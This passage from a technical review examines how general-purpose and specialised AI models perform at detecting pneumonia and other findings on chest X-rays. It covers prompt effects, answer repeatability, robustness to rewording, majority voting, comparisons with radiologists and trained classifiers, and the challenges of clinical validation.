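One explanation is that writing the list puts information from the image into words, such as "clear air spaces", and the model then predicts the label from both the words and the image. If so, the lists should mostly describe what is visible on the films, at least on those where the label improved.

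*Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that the description of an image affects the answer. Wu and colleagues gave several models questions about medical images along with a description by a stronger model. This raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B's step-by-step answers on one benchmark from 66.2% to 81.2%, though a good description may simply have contained the answer. Wrong descriptions lowered accuracy severely. Without such help, most models did worse when reasoning step by step than when answering directly. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, fell from 72.1% to 67.0% on average over five benchmarks. Wu and colleagues suspect that an early mistake in describing the image spreads through the rest of the reasoning. This could also be why GPT-4o gained nothing from longer reasoning after its feature list.

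McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether MedGemma's descriptions contain more information about pneumonia than its direct answers do. MedGemma described each of their 100 CheXpert films, and GPT-5.1 then judged from the description alone whether pneumonia was present. GPT-5.1 was right about 70% of the time, as were MedGemma's direct answers when averaged over the six wordings. The descriptions therefore contained information about the disease, but apparently no more than MedGemma could use when it answered directly.

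A second explanation is a shift in the decision threshold. GPT-4o tends to call normal films pneumonia, and the list helped mainly on normal films. Having to name features may just make the model less likely to answer "pneumonia", whichever features it names.

The bell-curve calculation shows when a change of threshold alone would be enough. An accuracy of 74% on a balanced test requires a d′ of at least 1.29. The bare label, with an accuracy of 64.5%, could have reached that d′ only if its errors were very one-sided, with a sensitivity of about 96% and a specificity of about 33%. GPT-4o's errors were that one-sided in the test on bacterial pneumonia, where its sensitivity was 99%, but in Chetla and colleagues' test its sensitivity was 85%. If the bare label's sensitivity was also 85%, the best threshold would give an accuracy of only about 67%, so the list must have improved discrimination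 too. Prahallad and Prahallad could settle much of this by publishing the sensitivity for each prompt.

It is also possible that any text before the label helps, because the model performs further computation for every token it writes. A list of irrelevant details would then help just as much. The change in accuracy rules out the possibility that GPT-4o would have given the same labels anyway and only listed features to match them.

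An experiment to decide between the explanations would use the same 400 films and vary only the text before the label. In one version, GPT-4o would write a list of irrelevant details, such as the position of the side marker and the collarbones, that was as long as its feature list. In another, it would receive a feature list it had written for a film with the opposite label. The tester would also compute the AUC from the stated confidences, to check whether GPT-4o ranked the films better or only shifted its threshold.

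| Explanation | AUC with the film's own feature list | Accuracy with a list of irrelevant details | Answer with a list from an opposite film |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list brings out evidence from the image | Rises | No gain | Tends to follow the list |
| The list moves the threshold | Stays the same | May rise | Mostly unchanged |
| Any additional text helps | Rises | Rises as much | Mostly unchanged |

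If GPT-4o's answers followed the borrowed lists, the listed features would be a cause of its answers, but the original lists could still describe features that are not on their films. To find out, radiologists who knew neither the reference label nor GPT-4o's answer would have to check each original list against its film. If the first explanation is right, the gain should come from films with accurate lists, and inaccurate lists should lead to wrong answers.

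The strict version of Bhowal and Mahanta's test replaces the model's own words with the borrowed list, which they could do because their models were open. With GPT-4o, a tester may have to put the list in the prompt, where it could have less influence, as they found with LLaVA-Med. A weak effect would then be inconclusive, and it would make sense to repeat the test on an open model. Two of the checks need no new answers from GPT-4o. If Prahallad and Prahallad kept its output, they already have the confidences for the AUC and the feature lists for the radiologists to read.

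## Whether the same image gets the same answer

A user who uploads the same X-ray twice may get "pneumonia" the first time and "normal" the second. Repeatability is how consistently a model gives the same answer to the same image and prompt. Robustness is how consistently its answer stays the same after a change that should not matter, such as rewording the question.

A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Claude 4 Sonnet, which labelled every Guangzhou film as pneumonia, would almost certainly call the normal ones pneumonia again. But poor repeatability does limit accuracy, because if a model gives two different yes-or-no answers to the same film, one of them must be wrong. A model whose two readings differ on 40% of films therefore cannot average more than 80% accuracy over both.

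### Where the variation comes from

The most common source is sampling, in which the system draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. For a choice between two words, it changes the odds as follows:

odds at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T)

Suppose the model gives "pneumonia" a probability of 60% at temperature T = 1, which is odds of 1.5. At T = 0.5 the odds become 1.5² = 2.25, or 69%, and at T = 0.1 the probability is 98%. At T = 0 the system always picks the more likely word. The answers become more repeatable but don't carry more information, since films with probabilities of 51% and 99% would both get "pneumonia" every time. Users can't always choose the temperature. *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message saying that the model accepts only the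 default value of 1.

Hosted models can answer the same input differently even at a temperature of 0, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. Servers process requests from several users in one batch, and according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the size of the batch can change how the server does the sums. The same X-ray can therefore get slightly different probabilities depending on what else the server is processing. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these fluctuations are negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, so borderline films should be affected most. Models that reason at length are affected more, because a small early rounding difference can change the rest of the reasoning, as *Understanding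 and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes.

How the image is prepared also matters. By default, OpenAI shrinks a film of 3,000 by 2,500 pixels for GPT-5.4 but keeps it at full size for GPT-5.5. Large reductions can lower accuracy. OpenRouter's *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs*, a company blog post, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 79.0% on a general image benchmark with automatic sizing and 65.2% at the low-detail setting. Moderate compression appears to do less harm. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) identified a level of JPEG compression that changed the answers of only one of the models tested, and no more than 5.3% of that model's answers in any group of images. However, the test images were everyday pictures, and the same compression may do more damage to the faint lines of an interstitial pneumonia.

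### Tubes and catheters

Güzel, Özenbaş and Saravi (2026), in *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, measured how prompts and repetition affected models' answers about chest X-rays. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 which of four devices were present: a breathing tube, a feeding tube, a central venous catheter (a line into a large vein) and a Swan–Ganz catheter, which runs through the heart into the lung artery. The models also judged whether the first three were correctly placed.

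Güzel and colleagues tested three prompts on 103 films: their standard prompt, a short one-paragraph version, and one that told the model to reason about each device first. GPT-4o's sensitivity for breathing tubes was 32% with the short prompt and 80% with the reasoning prompt. For feeding tubes, it ranged from 24% to 85%. Claude's and Gemini's sensitivity for feeding tubes varied less, from 54% to 73% and from 47% to 59% respectively. No prompt was best for everything, since the short one raised Gemini's sensitivity for Swan–Ganz catheters from 20% to 70%.

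Random variation probably contributed to these differences, but it can't explain the largest. If 40 of the films showed a feeding tube, chance would typically change the measured sensitivity by about 8 percentage points from run to run, but GPT-4o's sensitivity had a range of 61 points. A higher sensitivity may still reflect a lower decision threshold rather than better recognition.

Repeatability was tested by running the standard prompt three times on each of 50 films and calculating Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, for each pair of runs.

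| Device | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing tube | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Feeding tube | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Central venous catheter | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Swan–Ganz catheter | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The abstract gives a kappa range of 0.20 to 0.85, but the range in the full results is wider. If a model reports a feeding tube on half of the films, a kappa of 0.20 means that two runs agree on only 60% of them, compared with 50% by chance.

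The two kappas of 0 are not evidence of instability, because Gemini and Claude almost always answered that there was no Swan–Ganz catheter, and kappa is a poor measure of consistency when nearly all answers are the same. If one run reports the catheter on one film in 50 and the next run on none, they agree on 98% of the films, but the agreement expected by chance is also 98%, so kappa is 0.

GPT-4o's low values can't come from an update, because Güzel and colleagues used a fixed version from August 2024. But they left the temperature at each company's default, so the differences between the models may partly reflect those settings. Repeatability also varies between models from the same company. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), a test of 50 difficult radiology cases, kappa over three runs averaged 0.64 for GPT-5 and about 0 for Claude Opus 4.1.

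Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the most consistent answers overall about which devices were present, but it rarely detected misplaced ones. On the full set of 4,813 films, it missed all 10 misplaced breathing tubes, all 38 misplaced feeding tubes and 98% of the 347 misplaced central venous catheters, even though it was prompted to answer "abnormal" when in doubt.

### Collapsed lungs in children

Wang and colleagues got much more stable answers when they tested ChatGPT-5 on pneumothorax in October 2025. They used 380 films of patients under 18, half with a pneumothorax and half without any significant abnormality. One prompt asked only whether a pneumothorax was present. Another also told the model that it was an experienced paediatric radiologist, and a third added that it was working in an emergency department. They repeated the plain prompt after 48 hours and again two months later, when the chat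 interface ran ChatGPT-5.2.

| Prompt | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 57% | 96% | 77% |
| Radiologist | 57% | 97% | 77% |
| Radiologist in an emergency department | 61% | 98% | 79% |
| Plain, after 48 hours | 61% | 97% | 79% |
| Plain, after two months (ChatGPT-5.2) | 58% | 96% | 77% |

None of the differences was significant. These prompts were much more alike than those in the device study, which may be why they mattered less.

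Similar totals don't prove that individual films got the same answers. If 20 answers change from "present" to "absent" and 20 others change the opposite way, the number of positive answers stays the same. Wang and colleagues do not report agreement film by film, but their test statistics make it possible to estimate it. They compared the runs with McNemar's test, which in its usual corrected form is

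χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c)

where b and c are the numbers of films whose answer changed in each direction. If the test compared the yes-or-no answers, the published values fit 32 changed answers after 48 hours (19 to "present" and 13 to "absent") and 26 after two months. ChatGPT-5 would then have repeated its answer on 92% and 93% of the films, with kappas of about 0.80 and 0.84. The new version changed no more answers than a simple repeat had.

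Many of the errors also recurred. ChatGPT-5 missed 82 of the 190 pneumothoraces in the first run. At most 19 of these could have changed to "present" in the second, so it missed at least 63 both times. Small pneumothoraces were the main problem. Sensitivity was 18–22%, depending on the prompt, when the gap at the top of the lung was under 3 cm, compared with 75–79% for larger gaps.

Newer models can also have a stable average score while their answers to individual questions vary between runs. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol five times on clinical questions, some about chest X-rays. The overall score had a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points, but a question received the same score in two runs only about 80–92% of the time, depending on the question set and the method.

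### Rewording and reordering

*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) is the largest test of rewording on chest X-rays, with 26,850 questions and 92,856 rewordings that a language model judged to have the same meaning. Across nine models, rewording changed between 3% and 37% of answers. On questions from MIMIC-CXR, the rates were 19.3% for GPT-5-mini and 22.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These two models received only the 500 questions on which models had changed their answers most often, so their rates on ordinary questions are probably lower.

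Replacing a term with a synonym, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", changed only 6–8% of answers. Changing "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?" or a similar phrase changed 25–35%. In MedGemma-4B, Sadanandan and Behzadan traced part of the effect to an internal feature that responds to formal language. The model was more cautious when questions were formal and more likely to answer "yes" when they were casual, so changing the wording acted partly like shifting the decision threshold. Switching the feature off reduced the share of changed answers from 15.6% to 10.8% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points.

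A model's answers can also stay the same when a question is reworded because the model makes little use of the image. On questions about whether a finding was present, rewording changed 9.4% of MedGemma-27B's answers and 18.2% of MedGemma-4B's. But when a blank grey image replaced the X-ray, 85% of the 27B model's answers stayed the same, compared with 66% of the 4B model's.

Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (August 2026) tested newer general-purpose models in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, but on brain MRI scans rather than chest X-rays. The scans came from 90 patients, 45 with glioblastoma (a tumour that starts in the brain) and 45 with a metastasis from a cancer elsewhere. Laboratory examination of the tissue had confirmed every diagnosis. The models received each scan as a series of slices, typically about 20, and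 had to answer "glioblastoma", "metastasis" or "unsure".

Khoramfar and colleagues then reversed the slices, swapped the order in which the prompt named the two diagnoses, or reworded the prompt. None of these changes affects the evidence of disease. The table shows the share of patients for whom the answer changed. The first figure is for scans taken after an injection of contrast agent, and the second is for T2 scans, another common type.

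| Model | Slices reversed | Diagnoses swapped in the prompt | Prompt reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.6% / 14.4% | 5.6% / 11.1% | 5.6% / 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.1% / 21.1% | 6.7% / 11.1% | 3.3% / 11.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.8% / 16.7% | 14.4% / 16.7% | 8.9% / 5.6% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23.9% / 48.9% | 59.1% / 67.8% | 19.3% / 27.8% |

On the T2 scans, MedGemma's answers changed after the swap about as often as random picks from three answers would, which is 66.7% of the time. This is consistent with McLaughlin and colleagues' finding that a version of MedGemma depended heavily on the order of the options for chest X-rays.

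The smaller rates are harder to interpret because the study has no control in which the models read the same scans again, unchanged. A rate of 5.6% is only five patients, and ChatGPT-5 seems to have changed 7–8% of its pneumothorax answers when the prompt stayed the same. Khoramfar and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which should have reduced random changes but could not rule them out.

For GPT-5.4 on the T2 scans, about four in five changed answers went from wrong to right, partly because its original accuracy was only 52%. It never changed an answer to "unsure", so a user would have seen one definite diagnosis replace another. Reversing the slices also changed which side of the brain GPT-5.4 placed the tumour on in 20.5% of the T2 cases, although the individual images were the same.

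A single chest X-ray has no slices to reorder, so only the prompt changes apply directly to pneumonia classification. An equivalent test would vary the prompt's wording and the order of "normal" and "pneumonia" for each X-ray, and would also repeat one prompt unchanged for comparison.

### Asking again and taking a vote

A user might try to deal with unstable answers by asking several times. Suppose that two readings of one X-ray agree 60% of the time, similar to the repeat agreement that Gillette and colleagues found. If the model answers "pneumonia" with probability p, and each reading is independent, then

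p² + (1 − p)² = 0.6

which gives p = 0.72 or 0.28. The model therefore has a usual answer, which it gives 72% of the time, but the user doesn't know which one it is. A single reading is the usual answer with a probability of 72%. If two readings match, the probability rises to 0.72²/0.6, or about 87%. If they differ, the user has learned only that the model is undecided.

A majority vote makes the usual answer more likely to win, whether it is right or wrong.

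| Readings | Vote is correct if the usual answer is right | Vote is correct if the usual answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 28% |
| 3 | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 87% | 13% |
| 9 | 93% | 7% |

Suppose the usual answer is right for 70 of 100 such films. A single reading of each would be correct for about 59 films on average, and a vote of nine for about 67. More votes would bring the average closer to 70 but never above it. Voting makes the result worse on the other 30 films, because the usual answer is wrong. If a model usually mistakes collapsed lung tissue for pneumonia, a vote of nine will make that mistake more often than a single reading.

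Taking a majority vote over repeated answers can do little to correct a consistent error. In the dental study *Diagnostic accuracy and repeatability of ChatGPT using textual and radiographic data*, researchers asked ChatGPT-5 the same questions 30 times for each of 30 cases. Accuracy was above 95% on most questions but only 4.67% on one (42 of 900 answers). A majority requires at least 16 correct answers out of 30, so voting on that question could have given the right result for at most two of the 30 cases.

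The user could instead accept a "pneumonia" answer if any reading gives it, which has the same effect as lowering the decision threshold. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) shows the trade-off in a text task, in which GPT-5.4 sorted the same 1,131 research records twice. The first run kept 261 of the 316 relevant records and 232 irrelevant ones. Keeping every record that either run selected would have raised these numbers to 276 and 272.

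The voting calculations also assume that each reading starts in a new conversation. If the user asks "are you sure?" in the same chat, the model's input includes its first answer, so its second answer is not an independent reading.

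## How the models compare with radiologists and trained systems

*Evaluating ChatGPT's Efficacy in Pediatric Pneumonia Detection From Chest X-Rays* compares GPT-4o's accuracy of 61.2% on Guangzhou films with the 92.8% of the classifier that Kermany and colleagues trained when they published the dataset. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the comparison is not quite fair because the classifier had been trained on 5,232 films from the same hospital and the two tests used different samples of films.

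A fair comparison uses the same images, patient information and reference standard for every radiologist and system. Studies often fail to keep one of these the same. In the reader study by Lotfinia and colleagues, for example, the radiologists saw the films at a higher resolution than the systems did.

The tester also has to state each reader's decision threshold, because a very strict threshold can hide good discrimination, as it did for GPT-5.4 on fluid in the lungs. Comparing specificities at the same sensitivity avoids this problem.

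Kermany and colleagues' classifier had a sensitivity of 93.2% and a specificity of 90.1%. (On 390 pneumonia and 234 normal films, these figures give an accuracy of 92.0%, which doesn't match the published accuracy, so one of the three numbers is slightly off.) Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for GPT-4o, a stricter threshold that lowered the classifier's sensitivity to GPT-4o's 85% would raise its specificity to about 96%. GPT-4o's specificity was about 37%, so a difference in thresholds explains almost none of the gap.

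### Classifiers trained for the task

Later classifiers get nearly all the Guangzhou films right. In *Pediatric Pneumonia Detection from Chest X-Rays* (2026), a ResNet50 network classified 520 of 523 test films correctly, with two missed pneumonias and one false alarm. Training every layer of a network on the X-rays beat training only the last part by an average of 5.5 percentage points, so adapting the visual features helped.

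Pooled results across many datasets are lower. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pneumonia* (Zhu, Bak and Gao, 2026) cites Essa's 2025 meta-analysis of 15 studies and about 12,000 chest X-rays, which found a pooled sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 90%. If 100 of 1,000 patients had pneumonia, a classifier with these values would flag 178 patients, of whom 88 (49%) would have the disease. The same calculation gave 13% for GPT-4o and 28% for GPT-4.1.

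An older review of 59 papers, cited in *Navigating the Spectrum*, reported 98% sensitivity, 94% specificity and 99% accuracy. These figures can't all come from the same set of films, because accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity and must lie between them. They were presumably pooled from different groups of studies. *Navigating the Spectrum* attributes such high values to curated datasets in which disease is more common than in a clinic.

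Trained systems and radiologists perform more similarly than early claims suggested. *CheXNet* reported in 2017 that a classifier detected pneumonia "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". For its successor, CheXNeXt, Zhu and colleagues list an AUC of 0.851 for pneumonia on 420 films, compared with 0.823 for radiologists. The radiologists' confidence interval (0.779–0.856) lies almost entirely within the classifier's (0.781–0.911). *Novel Artificial Intelligence Chest X-ray Diagnostics* (Bosbach, Schoeni and Senge, 2025) found that, in routine hospital work, specialised systems matched radiologists on common findings but agreed with them less on rare ones and on films of patients lying down.

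### Away from the training hospital

A classifier's score at its own hospital doesn't reliably predict its score at another, and the size of the drop varies widely. In *NeuroPlast*, a network trained on films from Guangzhou fell from 97.9% to 79.5% when tested on a database from Qatar and Bangladesh, a smaller drop than Togunwa and colleagues measured in Nigeria. By contrast, *Ensemble localized patch residual convolution neural networks for pneumonia detection* reports 93% on an outside collection for a group of networks trained on the same Guangzhou films.

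The network in *NeuroPlast* made the familiar error of calling too many films pneumonia. Its sensitivity was 99.4%, but its specificity was only 59.4%. It still ranked the films well, with an AUC of 0.949, which would allow an accuracy of about 88% at a better threshold. Even that figure may overstate its performance, because that database draws partly on older public collections, including the Guangzhou set. If the network had trained on some of the pneumonia films, that would help explain its near-perfect sensitivity.

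*Benchmarking Chest X-ray Diagnosis Models Across Multinational Datasets* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. It tested eight chest X-ray models on six public collections and three private ones from China that none of the models had been trained on. Five match images with text, as CheXzero does, and three are conventional classifiers. The best model, MAVL, had a mean AUC of 0.82 on the public collections and 0.95 on the private ones.

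The public and private tests covered different tasks, so this does not show that films from new hospitals are easy to classify. MAVL's public average covers 24 findings, while its private average covers only pneumonia, pneumothorax, fluid around the lungs and fractures. One private set contains only films with a pneumothorax, films with a fracture and normal films, which makes it an easy test. Some of the public data was also not new to the models. Xu and colleagues tested on the whole of PadChest, a Spanish collection, and list it among the training data of MAVL and two of the conventional classifiers.

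The clear drop came with children. According to Xu and colleagues, all eight models had trained only on adults' films. Their mean AUC for pneumonia was 0.81 in adults and 0.57 in children. (The abstract gives 0.88 for adults, but the published confidence interval for the difference, 0.03 to 0.46, fits 0.81 better.)

| Model | AUC for pneumonia, adults | AUC for pneumonia, children |
|---|---|---|
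| ResNet | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| MAVL | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| CheXzero | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Mean of all eight | 0.81 | 0.57 |

The models' results varied so widely that the mean is a poor guide to any particular one. ResNet's performance barely dropped, while the five models missing from the table must have averaged about 0.46 in children, slightly worse than guessing. The children's set was also small, with only 371 films. A hospital that treats children would have to test the specific model it meant to use.

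### Five report-writing systems in an emergency department

Radiology-specific language models write a report instead of giving a score. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on 478 adults who came to a Seoul emergency department with a fever or respiratory symptoms. The models were the commercial system AIRead and four open models, Lingshu, MAIRA-2, MedGemma and MedVersa. Every patient also had a CT scan the same day, which served as the reference standard for individual findings. The finding closest to pneumonia in this study was lung opacity, which CT showed in 257 patients.

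Three chest radiologists also rated all the reports, including those by the hospital's own radiologists, without being told who or what had written them. A "serious miss" in the table is one that the raters judged both unacceptable and clinically significant. An "acceptable" report needed at most minor changes.

| Author of the report | Opacity: sensitivity | Opacity: specificity | Serious miss | Acceptable |
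|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital radiologists | 60.7% | 85.1% | 13.9% | 74.3% |
| AIRead | 77.8% | 70.6% | 5.3% | 84.5% |
| MedGemma | 76.7% | 47.5% | 16.8% | 71.4% |
| MAIRA-2 | 51.4% | 82.8% | 24.5% | 65.6% |
| MedVersa | 39.3% | 86.9% | 25.9% | 63.7% |
| Lingshu | 16.3% | 89.1% | 43.0% | 41.1% |

AIRead found 44 more opacities than the radiologists but also raised 32 more false alarms. Under the bell-curve assumption, AIRead and the radiologists both had an estimated AUC of 0.82, so AIRead seems to have used a lower threshold for opacities without being better at distinguishing them. MedGemma was about as sensitive as AIRead but raised 116 false alarms compared with AIRead's 65, and its estimated AUC was 0.68.

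The raters' preference for AIRead is harder to dismiss, since they had the films and could see what a report had left out. But the comparison put the radiologists at a disadvantage. Korean radiologists write concisely, so their reports had a median length of five words, and software searched those words for each finding. The reports mentioned only 16 of 75 enlarged hearts, while AIRead's mentioned 65. The radiologists probably saw most of the enlarged hearts they left out but did not think them worth writing down in an emergency, and they may have left out some opacities for the same reason.

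The radiologists were also under unusual strain. Residents wrote most of the reports until a national strike in 2024, after which specialists covered the emergency department on top of their normal work. The specialists did no better than the residents, with serious misses in 15.8% of ratings for specialists and 13.3% for residents. However, some radiologists may have seen the CT scan before finishing the report, which would have improved their results. One of the study's authors works for Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead.

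Lim and colleagues found hallucinations in 0.3% of ratings for AIRead and 17.4% for MAIRA-2. They counted only statements that nobody could derive from a single frontal film, such as a comparison with an earlier X-ray. An invented opacity would not count, so these rates are not comparable with the fabrications in *HalluCXR*.

A model that can answer a question about a finding will not necessarily mention that finding unasked. Lingshu mentioned none of the nine pneumothoraces in the Seoul study, although Lingshu-7B detected most cases in Kale and Bajwa's audit, where the prompt asked about pneumothorax directly. Nine cases are few, however, and the two studies may have used different versions of the model.

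### Adding the patient's history

The five systems in Seoul received no clinical information about the patients. In *Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic*, Bektaş Aksoy, Günaydın and colleagues (2026) gave the general-purpose models ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Microsoft Copilot each patient's history as well as the X-ray. They enrolled 120 adults with respiratory complaints at a Turkish hospital between October and December 2025, and used a standard form to record each patient's symptoms, smoking, other illnesses and examination findings. Each model named one diagnosis per patient, and the researchers sorted the diagnoses into 11 categories.

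Three lung specialists who had not met the patients diagnosed them from the same material, and the diagnosis that at least two specialists agreed on became the reference.

| | Agreement with the reference | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor who examined the patient | 90.8% | 0.915 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 0.58 |
| Copilot | 63.3% | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.3% | 0.39 |

(Kappa cannot be higher than the raw agreement, so the doctor's 0.915 must be a mistake. The published counts give about 0.89.)

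The doctor's 90.8% is not a fair target for the models, because the doctor had examined the patient and could order blood and breathing tests. The three specialists had the same information as the models, but they defined the reference, so their agreement with it is partly guaranteed. A fairer test would compare each specialist with the diagnosis the other two agreed on, and compare each model with that same diagnosis. The specialists would probably still score well above the models, since they agreed closely with one another (kappa 0.88).

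Only four patients had pneumonia. ChatGPT and Gemini identified all four and Copilot identified three, but with so few cases, a perfect score is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 40%. The false positives are more informative because 116 patients did not have pneumonia. ChatGPT wrongly diagnosed it in seven of them, for a specificity of 94%. This is far higher than GPT-4o's specificity on the Guangzhou films, but ChatGPT could choose among 11 categories instead of two and had clinical information, such as whether a patient had a long history of wheezing.

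Bektaş Aksoy and colleagues never gave the models the history alone or the X-ray alone, so their study cannot show how much the X-rays contributed. The mix of diagnoses suggests that the models' answers depended mostly on the history. Asthma was the most common diagnosis, with 43 patients, and an X-ray is usually normal in asthma. Pneumonia, lung cancer and bronchiectasis (permanently widened airways), which are more likely to be visible on an X-ray, made up only ten of the 120 reference diagnoses. ChatGPT and Copilot missed all three lung cancers. A clear X-ray can still help by ruling out pneumonia, and a model that read the X-rays better might have avoided some of the seven false alarms.

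To separate the contributions of the form and the film, the models would need to diagnose every patient three times, in separate conversations, with the form alone, the film alone and both together. The film's contribution would be the gain from adding it to the form. A fourth round, with another patient's film, would serve as a swap test.

### How much newer models gain from images

Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026), in *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, applied most of this design to examination questions. They gave the models 327 questions from the test that Japanese radiologists take after at least five years of training, each with and without its images. The questions cover all of radiology, so chest X-rays are only a small part. They are not publicly available online, so the models are less likely to have seen them in training.

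| Model | Release | Without images | With images | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 61.5% | 70.9% | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 71.6% | 74.6% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 70.3% | 76.8% | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 74.3% | 85.3% | 11.0 |

GPT-5.1's gain was not significant (p = 0.24), but the images may still have helped it. The p-value implies a confidence interval from a slight loss to a gain of about 7.5 points, which includes Claude's result.

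On the 94 questions from 2025, the researchers also tested the models with images from a different question. Gemini 3 Pro got 83 right with the correct images, 72 without any and 65 with the wrong ones. With the wrong images, GPT-5.1 fell from 75 to 69 and Claude from 75 to 71. Since the wrong images lowered all three scores, the models probably used the images to some extent. Claude got 76 right without images, one more than with the correct ones, so its overall gain from images came entirely from the earlier years' questions.

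Five radiologists who had just passed the 2025 examination scored between 65% and 83%, with a mean of 72%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 88%. But the three newer models scored 77–81% without images, still above the radiologists' mean, so much of their advantage comes from knowledge and from clues in the text. Outscoring radiologists on this examination is therefore poor evidence that a model reads images better than they do. The radiologists also had to reconstruct their answers three months later, partly from memory.

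The trend over time is more convincing, because the examination stayed much the same. In the group's earlier work, GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023, scored 45%, and the images did not improve its score. Two years later, Gemini 3 Pro scored 85%, and the images raised its score by 11 points. It still made some of the same kinds of mistakes as before. Two radiologists rated its description of the images as poor for 13 of the 94 questions, and for seven of these it described a lesion that was not there.

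The writer of an examination question has also done some of the radiologist's work by choosing images that show the abnormality and listing the possible answers. Miki and colleagues point out that finding an abnormality among many normal images is a different skill, which they did not test. Pneumonia detection mostly requires this skill.

### Whether general-purpose models will catch up

One argument for general-purpose models is that they have improved quickly. GPT-4.1 did far better than GPT-4o on the bacterial pneumonia films, and by 2026 GPT-6 Luna Decisions had reached an AUC of 0.95 on a version of the Guangzhou test films. This is still below the best trained classifiers on those films, but about the same as the 0.949 that the classifier in *NeuroPlast* reached on films from a different source than its training data. Four of the five medically trained systems tested in Seoul made more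 serious misses than the hospital's radiologists, so training on medical images does not guarantee quality. A general-purpose model can also consider the patient's history and answer questions that its developers did not foresee, while the published version of MAVL is limited to 24 labels.

If this argument is right, general-purpose models should catch up with trained classifiers first at hospitals absent from both systems' training data, where the classifier no longer benefits from having trained on images from the same hospital. At these hospitals, each new general-purpose model should produce fewer false positives than the last at the same sensitivity, until one matches the classifier. General-purpose models should also lose less accuracy on children's X-rays than a classifier trained on adults.

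The makers of specialised models can also benefit from advances in general-purpose ones, by training the newest open model further on X-rays. MedGemma is such a model, and in Wienholt and colleagues' tests it ranked the CheXpert films far better than Gemma 3 did. With a specialised system for a fixed task, a hospital can also set the threshold using its own films and keep the same version for years, whereas the company behind a hosted model may change or withdraw it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer available when Miki and colleagues wanted to repeat their test in January 2026.

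If this argument is right, a model with further training on X-rays will remain more accurate than the model it was built from, however much the original improves, and the gap will be largest at hospitals that supplied training images. The gap should shrink as both models approach the limit set by errors in the labels. At that limit, only a better reference standard, such as CT, could show which is more accurate.

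The two predictions are compatible, because one is about unfamiliar hospitals and the other is about hospitals with their own labelled X-rays. For a single yes-or-no question at a hospital with labelled X-rays, the evidence favours the specialised system. There is too little evidence to say which is better at unfamiliar hospitals. No published study appears to have tested a general-purpose model from 2026 and a system such as AIRead on the same patients, with CT as the reference and both thresholds set to the same sensitivity. The 478 patients in Seoul would be a good group to start with, because their X-rays, CT readings and ratings already exist.

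## Why validation for clinical use is hard

A hospital that reads about a model with 90% accuracy on a public dataset may want to use it on its own patients. To conclude from the score that this would be safe, the hospital needs at least six premises:

1. Its patients resemble those in the dataset.
2. It will run the same model that the researchers tested.
3. The test included enough pneumonias to measure the error rates precisely.
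4. Doctors or patients will use the answers in the way the test assumed.
5. More accurate answers will lead to better health.
6. Somebody is responsible for the system's errors in this use.

The score can be correct even if all six are false.

### Whether the patients are alike

External validation means testing a model on patients from a hospital, region or period that contributed nothing to its development. Outsiders can't confirm that a public dataset meets this condition for a closed general-purpose model, because the films may have been in the training data. Prospective validation avoids this problem because the films do not yet exist when the model's training ends. Researchers fix the model, prompt, decision threshold and analysis, then enrol patients as they arrive. Such studies are rare. In a review by Zhu and colleagues, a large majority of the studies of AI for pneumonia were retrospective,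 meaning they used existing records.

The Guangzhou films show children aged one to five, so a score on them is weak evidence about a 75-year-old with heart failure. Even among patients of the same age, sensitivity depends on which kinds of pneumonia they have. If a share w of the pneumonias is lobar and the rest is interstitial, then

sensitivity = w · (sensitivity for lobar) + (1 − w) · (sensitivity for interstitial)

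Suppose a model detects 95% of lobar pneumonias and 60% of the fainter interstitial ones. On a test set where 80% of the pneumonias are lobar and the rest are interstitial, its sensitivity is 88%. In a clinic where 40% are lobar, its sensitivity is 74%, even though its detection rate for each type is the same.

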